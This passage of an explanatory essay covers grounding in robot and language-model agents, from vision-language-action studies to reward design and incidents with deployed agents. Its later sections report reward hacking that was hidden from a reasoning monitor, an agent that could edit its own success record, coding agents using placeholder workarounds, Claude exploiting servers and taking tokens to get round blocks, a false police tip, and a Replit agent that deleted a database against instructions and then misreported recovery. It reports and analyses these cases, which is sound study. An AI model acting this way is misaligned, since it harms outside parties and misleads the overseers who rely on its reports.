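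People also want to tell a robot how to do a task, for example by asking it to hold a carrot by its green end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested five models on this in simulation. They collected failed attempts and had another AI model watch each one and write a correction. They checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 described what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed attempt in three ways: with new random numbers and no correction, with the correction, and with the correction reversed, so that "higher" might become "lower".

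For the three general-purpose models, a plain retry succeeded in 28.2% of the cases that had failed, the correction in 12.8% and the reversed correction in 11.8%. Comparing the corrections with the retry is slightly unfair to the corrections, because their runs kept the random numbers that had led to the failure. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the correction and the reversed correction, where none of the five models, including two designed to follow instructions more closely, showed a statistically clear difference.

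Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole demonstration. For example, the text stays "put the carrot on the plate" while the arm approaches, grips and lifts. They retrained the models on the same movements with descriptions of each stage. The robots then moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of attempts, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. But their task completion rates did not consistently improve. No model was reliable in a new test whose tasks required following the advice, such as taking a given path around a transparent barrier.

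### The robots of late 2026

The newest models are much more dexterous. On 10 November 2026, Parada announced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It came just over three months after Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a robot from its feet to its fingertips, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The Chinese technology site 智东西 compares success rates on individual tasks with those of an earlier model in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

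Google has also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. If the 96% applies to each bracket and the errors are independent, a container of 20 brackets would be filled without error about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

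These results show skill with objects in real places, which tests with simulated bottles can't show. They are weaker evidence of how well robots follow language, since a robot that sorts brackets all day could do well while ignoring most of its instruction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists an older model's progress scores as 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the robot needed new movements. On Google's tests, unfamiliar wording lowered that model's score less than unfamiliar movements did.

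General-purpose models can now steer a robot without a network that specialises in movement. In a test described by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra chose where the robot's hand should go at every step. It averaged 22.5% on RoboDojo, a set of difficult simulated tasks, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 entries on the leaderboard in September 2026. It did best on unfamiliar and open-ended tasks and trailed on those requiring precision. On another benchmark, which requires the robot to remember earlier events, the same model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, compared with 60.8% for the best trained system.

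### What a camera leaves out

Many ordinary phrases identify objects by something a camera can't detect. Lindes and Skiker list seven ways people identify an object for a robot. Colour, shape and position are visible, but "the knife drawer" may look the same as the drawer below it and differ only in how the household uses it. "The knife" may mean the one somebody used to slice the bread ten minutes ago. Verbs have the same difficulty. "Cook the potato" doesn't specify a method, and "cook an egg" could mean boiling, frying or scrambling it.

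To handle these phrases, a robot needs a memory and a way to ask questions; better vision would add little. A language model supplies general knowledge about kitchens, but it can't learn from its training text where this family keeps its knives. Lindes and Skiker propose an agent that learns such facts gradually from the people it works with, but they have only sketched how to build it. Similarly, a robot in the online shop's warehouse could, unlike the refund agent, open a parcel and see a jacket, but it could not see whether the jacket was within its return period.

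The robot benchmarks use concrete nouns like "bowl", "mug" and "butter", so they provide no evidence about abstract words like "warranty" or "justice". Harnad argues that definitions can extend grounding from concrete words to abstract ones, but none of the robot studies described here tested this. A test could compare two copies of a robot, one that learned "heavy" and "breakable" by dropping things and one that learned them from text, to see whether the first uses a word like "liability" better.

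Most of this research takes place in simulation, and transfer to real robots is uneven. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs to insert a charger. A program developed entirely in simulation failed in every real trial because the robot could not grasp the plug. When the agent worked on the real robot and consulted the simulation as needed, the finished program succeeded every time. For another system, which controls a four-legged robot with an arm, programs and controllers from simulation worked in 18 of 20 real trials on one task and 16 of 20 on another. A simulator contains only the friction, flexibility and lighting that somebody put into it, so a robot trained there has in effect learned its words only under those conditions, even if it later works in the real world.

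### Reference or a useful correlation

Harnad would not regard any of these robots as fully grounded, because he requires a system to be able to do everything humans can do with things. Floridi and colleagues would class every camera image as "still content". Evidence from robots could count for more under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, which require a state that carries information about a thing, that the system uses for that information, and that it has kept through learning for that reason.

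LIBERO-PRO helps with the first two conditions because it separates things that normally occur together. On the standard test, the robot would succeed whether a state linked to "salad dressing" tracked the bottle, its location or the general look of the scene. After the changes, a robot that goes to the old location was relying on location. If a robot found the bottle wherever it stood and stopped when the bottle was missing, location and scene would no longer explain its success. It might still be tracking the label, but people generally do that in supermarkets too.

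Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which a vision-language-action model drops an object on the way to its destination, carries on, and "places" it with an empty gripper. The demonstrations contain very few drops, so the model has hardly any examples of going back for a dropped object. The researchers added a check on whether the task was complete and a second model to finish the remaining steps. With these additions, a real robot put all four pieces of fruit into a basket in 16 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 without them. Brooks was right that the world is always available to consult, but a robot benefits from looking again only if its design or training leads it to act differently when its gripper is empty.

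The condition about learning is harder to meet with demonstrations alone. Training π0.5 on a demonstration reduces the error between its movement and the demonstrator's. Because the demonstrator was handling a real or simulated bottle, states that track the bottle will often help reduce this error, and training may keep them for that reason. But a state that tracks the bottle's usual position helps just as much whenever the bottle is there, and the error doesn't depend on whether the robot itself gets the bottle into the basket.

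## Experiments that train models on the results of their actions

Training on results provides feedback that demonstrations lack, because the model acts and is then scored on what happens next. Like preference tuning, it uses reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on the effects of the model's text rather than on people's opinions of it.

### From an outcome to a changed model

One round of training has four steps:

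1. The model receives a situation and picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. Software or a robot carries out the action, and something happens.
3. A judge turns what happened into a number, the reward. The judge can be a person, a program, a sensor or another model.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with better than usual rewards become more probable and the others less.

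The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible. If π(*a*) is the probability that the model takes action *a*, and *r*(*a*) is the average reward for that action, training tries to raise

*J* = Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the actions the model could take.

Suppose a refund agent has two options at the end of a chat. It can call the refund tool, which it does with probability 0.2, or it can just write that the refund is on its way, with probability 0.8. The judge gives 1 if the money arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the tool always works. The usual reward, *b*, is therefore 0.2. The network computes its probabilities from a score *z*ᵢ for each option, and a simple training rule changes each score by

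η(*r* − *b*)(*c*ᵢ − πᵢ),

where η sets the size of the step and *c*ᵢ is 1 for the option taken and 0 for the other.

If the agent calls the tool, the reward is 1, which is 0.8 better than usual. With η = 1, the score for calling the tool rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the other score falls by 0.64. The probability of calling the tool goes from 0.20 to 0.47. If the agent only announces the refund, the reward is 0.2 worse than usual, and the probability of calling the tool rises to 0.21. Real training has to take far smaller steps and average them over many attempts, because an attempt may contain hundreds of actions and only one reward at the end, which raises the probability of the useless actions along with the useful ones.

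### A room made of text

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) was the first clear test of this idea on a language model. It used Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model had to navigate a simulated room using only written descriptions. Typical tasks were to go to an object, put one object next to another, or find the key whose colour matched a locked door.

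The model could give six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". At each step, the researchers multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of each command, then rescaled the six results so they added up to 1. The choice of action therefore drew on what the model had already learned about the words. The simulator gave a reward for completing the task.

The model succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. The same network, started without language training, was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. So language training had given the model useful knowledge about rooms and keys, and practice made that knowledge much easier to use.

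Carta and colleagues then tested the trained model with different words. Unfamiliar nouns such as "tree" made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered the success rate by only 13%. But replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%. When the researchers translated everything into French, the model succeeded in 2% of attempts at the simplest task, compared with 30% for random commands. Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences, so it had some knowledge of how the French and English commands correspond, but this didn't enable it to use the new skill in French. Training seems to have linked the effects of moving to particular English phrases more than to a general concept of going forward.

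The study also compared learning from practice with learning by imitation. On the task of going to an object, the model that had learned from its own attempts succeeded 82% of the time. A copy trained on the same number of steps from a scripted program that never fails succeeded 73% of the time. With invented names, the figures were 74% and 63%. The margins of error are about seven points, so the advantage is modest. Some advantage would be expected, because the scripted program never gets lost and its records therefore contain no examples of recovering.

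Carta and colleagues call the result "functional grounding", meaning that the system's use of symbols fits the environment's workings well enough for the system to act there. This is a weaker claim than saying that the symbols refer to things. Still, the reward depended on reaching the object, so training would tend to keep internal states that track it, although the object was only an entry in a simulator.

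### Rewards without a rater

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their actions. Silver and Sutton object to human ratings made before those results are known. If experts rate a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, a model trained on their ratings can never discover a recipe that they underrate. If a person bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward measures a consequence. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards, and their examples include exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a fitness assistant and measured carbon dioxide for a system that works on climate.

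Mathematics suits this training well because a computer can check the work quickly. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. The reward is almost identical to what people want, because they want a valid proof and the checker tests for exactly that. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended problem.

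Other checkable tasks have less strict checks. A checker that compares only the final number in a calculation will reward a model that reached it by bad reasoning, and one that runs a program on twenty test cases will reward a program that passes them but fails on another input. Training with these checks has still produced a great deal of skill. It provides little evidence about grounding words for physical things, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't depend on where any physical object is.

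Forecasting brings the outside world back in. A developer asks a model for the probability *p* that some event will happen, waits, sets *y* to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and gives the reward

1 − (*p* − *y*)².

If the true chance of the event is *q*, the average reward works out as

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by forecasting the true chance. A cruder reward, such as 1 for being on the right side of 50%, would be the same for forecasts of 51% and 99%.

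The developer doesn't always have to wait for events to resolve. If a model's training text ends in March, questions that resolved in April already have answers that the model hasn't read. This works only if nothing written later leaks into the material the model consults. The official answer can also be wrong, as when a statistical agency revises a figure after the question has closed. Forecasting also doesn't teach a model to bring about an outcome, as an agent issuing refunds must, because the model only predicts events that it doesn't influence.

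### Feedback that leaves the model unchanged

A system can also learn from results while the language model's parameters stay fixed. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a coding agent for robots. The software records every call to the robot's cameras, route planner and arm, with images from just before and after each call.

In one case, a robot could see a radio on a table but never got to it. The record showed that the camera had located the radio correctly, but the route planner had rejected every destination as too close to the table's edge. The agent rewrote the program to try other angles of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. The system saved the fix in a library of skills, which are short notes that describe a failure, when it tends to occur and what to do about it. A fix enters the library only after a second agent has reproduced it.

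On 60 of LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, programs that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote without this feedback succeeded 14% of the time on average. The execution records and the library raised the success rate to 62%, and a search through more varied programs raised it to 72%. The robots practised on fifteen layouts of each task and were tested on fifty others, so the programs relied on more than fixed positions.

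Success fell on some tasks even though the average rose. When the robot had to put a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the first program succeeded in every test, while the repaired one succeeded in 24%. Those two components were also introduced together, so the 14% and 62% don't show how much each contributed. A separate experiment isolated the library's effect on longer tasks, with no chance to practise. Success rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with one built from 90 earlier tasks.

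Newer models need less practice, so they gain less from it. Lu and colleagues reached 99% across all 80 altered tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) got the 87% in *OpenRUA* from Claude Opus 5 without letting it practise the tasks.

ASPIRE complicates the question of what, if anything, becomes grounded. If learning from consequences gives a state its reference, the language model's states gained none from this learning, which changed only the programs and notes in the library. For example, a note about approaching radios from another side was kept because it worked, but deleting the library would leave the model as it was before the first radio task.

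### Judges that pass failures

The simulator showed whether each of ASPIRE's attempts had succeeded. A real kitchen provides no such signal, so developers increasingly have a vision-language model judge success from a recording. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen sources. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge identified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

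The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when the video showed which object had moved, but badly when the answer depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On a set of assembly tasks, no judge scored above 0.60. The models tended to label unclear cases as successes, and longer reasoning didn't help. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised the best score by 2.3 points; it corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Models built to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

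A judge with a score of 0.77 can reward more failures than successes when successes are rare. Suppose it correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot early in training succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge will reward 77 successes and 207 failures, so almost three quarters of the rewards will go to failed attempts.

Checks that an agent writes for itself can be just as unreliable. *RHO*, another system that improves its own robot programs, added a routine to confirm that the gripper had lifted the right object. On one group of altered tasks, that routine wrongly reported a lift in 325 of 439 failed trials. The gripper was empty, and the routine had misidentified another object, or visual noise near the gripper, as the target.

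Even a program with full access to the simulator can apply the wrong test. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the failures analysed for OpenRUA involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. On LIBERO-PRO alone, Chu and colleagues found such problems in 59 of 104 failures. For example, a robot might put a bowl on a plate and fail because the bowl was a centimetre further from the centre than an unstated limit allowed.

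OpenRUA's agent never saw these conditions, whereas ASPIRE practises against the benchmark's own score. Both used Claude Opus 5, and ASPIRE averaged about 93% over the eight groups of tasks on which OpenRUA scored 87%. ASPIRE's ready-made functions for perception and movement could explain the difference, but some of it may come from learning what the benchmark accepts as success, which would not help in a real kitchen.

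### The reward and the event it stands for

The training rule for the refund agent contains the reward *r* but no term for the money, so training responds to whatever produces *r*. This limits how far rewarding the outcome itself, though an attractive idea, can solve the problem with human raters. Something always has to report the outcome, and the agent is rewarded based on that report.

Let *E*(*a*) be the chance that the intended event happens after action *a*. Let *s*(*a*) be the chance that the judge reports success when the event has happened, and *f*(*a*) the chance that it reports success when the event hasn't. The average reward is then

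*r*(*a*) = *s*(*a*)*E*(*a*) + *f*(*a*)(1 − *E*(*a*)).

If the judge's error rates are the same for every action, this becomes

*r*(*a*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*E*(*a*).

As long as *s* is larger than *f*, a judge that is wrong very often can still be used for training, because the action with the highest reward is also the one most likely to bring about the event. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, *s* − *f* is 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54. This shrinks the differences in reward between actions by about half, which slows learning but still favors the right actions.

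Problems arise when the error rates depend on the action. For example, a shop might reward its agent whenever the order database shows "refunded", even though the agent can edit that database.

| Action | Chance that the money arrives | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Request the transfer and record it once it has gone through | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Edit the record and request nothing | 0 | 1 |

The first action is better for the customer, but the second earns more reward. The judge is nearly perfect on ordinary refunds, so testing it on a sample of past orders wouldn't reveal this problem. The agent won't necessarily learn the second action, because it has to try that action at least once before training can make it more likely. But a more capable agent will try more things, and one success is enough for training to start reinforcing the action.

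The errors of FailBench's judges are uneven in this way. The judges can detect that a robot moved the wrong object but often miss that a peg is loose. Training a robot on such a judge's feedback does little to teach it to push the peg all the way in.

The same point affects what a trained state refers to. If a state's function is whatever training kept it for, then the state tracks the reward rather than the event wherever the two did not match during training.

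### How much can a faulty judge cost?

In *Grounded Scaling* (June 2026), Ding and Wang propose a mathematical limit on this gap. They argue that progress in AI depends on environments that supply facts a system can verify, such as whether a parcel arrived. Ding and Wang call this supply "grounding" and say they don't mean Harnad's problem. They conclude that commercial marketplaces are especially good environments for training. Both work at Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

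Let *V* be the distribution of outcomes according to the judge and *V*\* the true distribution. Let ε be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one to the other, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and let *C* be the largest possible size of the reward. Then

true average reward ≥ measured average reward − *C*√(2ε).

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the last term is 0.2. An agent with a measured success rate of 90% therefore succeeds at least 70% of the time.

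The inequality is correct, but it doesn't establish Ding and Wang's claim that a judge's errors set a ceiling on what more training can achieve. It puts an upper bound on the loss without showing that there has to be any loss. It also requires ε to be small for the agent's behaviour after training, but training moves that behaviour towards the judge's mistakes. For the agent that edits the database, the judge reports success every time and the true success rate is zero. The divergence is therefore infinite, and the inequality gives no useful bound in the case where a shop would most need one.

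### A penalty on talking about shortcuts

Google accidentally ran into a gap between signal and event in one small training run. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is solving a task or exploiting a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). In this run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong.

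Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of reward hacks with no mention of the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, hacks with no mention of the shortcut became about four times as common.

The results are consistent with how the penalty was calculated. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty depended partly on whether the reasoning mentioned them. The model could therefore lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and during training it wrote about them less. In a comparable run where the judge could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore a much more likely cause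 of the drop in mentions than training in general, although this was one small run and the model was never used in a product.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google gives up a reward signal so that it can keep using the reasoning as evidence. If developers had looked only at the reasoning in this run, they would have concluded that the model was improving.

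### Consequences that come late, rarely or once

The agent in the worked example learned within seconds whether the money had arrived. A real refund can take weeks to settle, and by then the agent will have handled thousands of other orders under the old parameters. Rewarding an earlier sign, such as the payment company's "succeeded" status, would shorten the delay, but the faster the reward, the less directly it depends on the money arriving.

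Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could learn to predict the consequences of its actions, including rewards, and plan with those predictions instead of waiting for the results. This helps with outcomes that are slow but common, and least with rare ones, because they hardly ever occur in the experience the agent learns from.

Physical trials are also slow and expensive. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real two-armed robot. Its first attempt ended after 51 minutes with the cube unsolved. By the third, each completed turn took 3 minutes instead of 17 and cost $2.89 instead of $16.85, but a person still had to scramble the cube and reset the scene between attempts. Skills learned in simulation can reduce the expense. With notes that ASPIRE had written in simulation, a real robot lifted a drinks can in 19 of 20 trials instead of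 13, and worked a drawer in 11 of 20 instead of none. Simulation can also require a lot of computing. Li and colleagues cite a system that writes practice worlds for robots, where one full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

The other bound in *Grounded Scaling* covers long tasks, which also make rewards scarce. If the environment responds correctly at each step with probability δ, and the steps are independent, a task of *k* steps succeeds with probability at most δᵏ. Ding and Wang give the example of an agent that buys supplies in six steps, which succeeds 53% of the time at δ = 0.9 and 26% of the time at δ = 0.8.

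Ding and Wang acknowledge that the arithmetic is standard. Its weakness is that it assumes that no step can be repeated and that failures are independent. If the agent may try each step twice, the chance of completing six steps at δ = 0.9 rises from 53% to 94%. They answer that time and cost keep retries few. A better answer is that some steps aren't safe to repeat, since repeating a payment request may cause a second payment.

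Failures also tend to cluster, because a website that is down for one step is usually down for the next. Clustering can push success above δᵏ, as Ding and Wang concede, but they are wrong that success must still fall exponentially with length unless some sessions are flawless. The bound therefore doesn't show how much harder long tasks are. Suppose each session has its own reliability, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Flawless sessions then have probability zero, yet the chance of completing *k* steps is 1/(*k* + 1), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. For six steps it is 14%, compared with 1.6% under the independent formula with the same average reliability.

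Rare harms are difficult to train against because training can only respond to what happens during it. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, an agent that takes it 1,000 times in training has a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. An agent that never sees it can't learn from training that the action is less safe than one that never causes a disaster. Developers can make the disaster more frequent in simulation, but only if someone has thought of it.

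Silver and Sutton also propose letting users correct the reward. A user who wants to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate and sleep, and the system would adjust the mixture if the user became unhappy with the results. They expect this to catch many badly chosen rewards before much harm is done, but admit that it can't guarantee good aims. An agent could use flattery to raise the user's reported satisfaction, which is itself a signal. The correction also comes after the consequence. This is acceptable for a dull exercise plan, which the user can drop the following week, but not for an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records. Training on the very low reward that follows will make the agent less likely to repeat the action, but it can't restore the records.

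## What deployed agents do when their outputs have real effects

Companies now run agents on live websites, real shops and working code, and some have published accounts of what happened. These agents can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent handling the jacket refund. An agent can be wrong about the current state, such as whether the shop has the jacket, or about the effect of its action, such as how much money will move. It can also claim to have done something it didn't do. "Wrong about" means only that the agent's actions or words presuppose something false.

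### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026, agents running on Claude translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised them. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

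Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents first worked through about 16,000 errors from the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, and then through the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, because skipping failing tests would also have lowered that number.

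At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each agent's work. They received only the changed code and an instruction to assume it was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but freed a piece of memory immediately after handing it to another program to close later.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and changing the agents' instructions. About two minutes into the full run, one agent used a command that sets aside unsaved work, and another used one that discards it. Either command is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but many agents were sharing the same folder, and both agents wrongly acted as if nobody else's work was there. Sumner banned the commands.

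Later, he asked the agents to get all the code to compile, and some replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. They openly defended these workarounds in long comments. The code compiled, as he had asked, but the replaced functions didn't work. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the placeholders stopped within hours.

The tests still missed some errors in what the code did. The new version had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program. The Rust equivalent runs in the version developers use for testing but is left out of the version they release, so the released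 program stopped adding the file.

The port is in real use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which matches Sumner's account. The agents did well where they could quickly learn the result of a change and undo most mistakes. They also had a million prewritten checks, which few jobs provide.

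### A shop in an office

A small shop provides much less feedback. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs moved the goods. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

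Some of the loss came from poor judgement. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but the agent didn't take the offer. It bought metal cubes as novelty items and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts, although nearly all of them worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount.

Other errors broke particular links between words and the world. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had invented, which was an error about the state of the world. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That was an error about effects, because no output could let it deliver anything in person. After employees questioned this, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never taken place, which was an error in reporting its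 own actions.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it used newer models, gave the agent better records of what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent still needed outside correction. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures trading since 1958. Because the model, the records and the procedures all changed, it is unclear how much each contributed to the better results.

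### Working around an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions Claude took on outside websites and systems without its developers intending it. The report sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limit. A Korean developer's summary, 박정환's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), gives an example of each.

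| What stood in the way | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A university's tool for scientific analysis returned an error | Found a flaw in a program on the university's server and used it to run the calculation there |
| A practice form would not open | Went to the real form |
| A local government's map site required an access token | Found a working token in the site's settings file and sent requests straight to the server |
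| Claude's tool for fetching web pages limited the length of addresses | Shortened the addresses with a free public service |

In the university case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a script that returned any file requested and used it to copy the script's own code. In that code, the model found a way to make the server treat input as a command. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the agency's fee.

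Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". None of the three errors from the refund example explains it well. Claude was right that the token worked and about what the server would return. An agent with a poorer grasp of cause and effect would have given up at the error message. These agents tracked the effects that mattered for finishing the task, but gave too little weight to whether the server's owners had allowed those effects.

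Training may have encouraged this. According to 박정환's summary of Anthropic's explanation, a model rewarded in training for getting around a restriction can learn that doing so works and try it elsewhere. Anthropic also thinks that clearer tasks naming the permitted targets and actions could have prevented some of the cases. It adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

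In the best-known case in the report, nothing was in the model's way, so the case doesn't fit the pattern of persistence. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. The page had a form for tips.

In the submission quoted in Bot Mutiny, the model wrote that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should contact it if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty, so nobody could have replied.

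The instructions had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A rule against buying things makes little sense unless the pages are live, so the model had some indication that the websites were real. Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", without trying to mislead anyone, but adds that this view may change.

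Under that explanation, the model may have treated the page as an exercise, which would be an error about the state. Or it may have treated the page as real without considering that a detective might read what it submitted, which would be an error about the effect. The second seems more likely given the instructions, but the text of the tip fits both. In either case, the model submitted a false statement to the police, in words that would have been harmless as a sample.

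The actual harm was small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had not discovered the submission until 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The model had also received no feedback that could have shown the tip was a mistake.

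Anthropic responded mainly by changing what its agents can reach. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed computers with stronger containment. It is also changing the training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough. When Anthropic tried new blocking software on the cases in the report, it stopped all of them, but this is a weak test because the developers knew those cases when they built the software.

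### Told that it was a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it was connected to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude seems simply to have been wrong about its environment because the testers had misinformed it.

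To check whether that error was the whole cause, Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, then reran the model from that point. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. So the model could describe the consequences more accurately without changing what it did. Similarly, the probes found information inside a network that the network wasn't using, though here the information was in the model's output.

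The result comes from an unusual setting, in which the exercises instructed Claude to attack computers and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products. In some of the incidents, the model tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The rerun is still better evidence about causes than the incidents, because it changed only one thing.

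### A deleted database

A case from July 2025 involved both destroyed data and a false report. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about the experience as it happened. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

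The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have done him more harm than the deletion did.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries returned nothing. This account is not reliable evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce an explanation that sounds like one a person would give. Only a record of the commands could confirm that the empty results came first. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones, which would have limited the damage whatever caused the agent's actions.

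### What the counts leave out

None of these cases shows how often agents go wrong. Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents is unusual because it gives the number of transcripts searched. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, or one in 120 million, and nothing else as serious. Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to break into anything.

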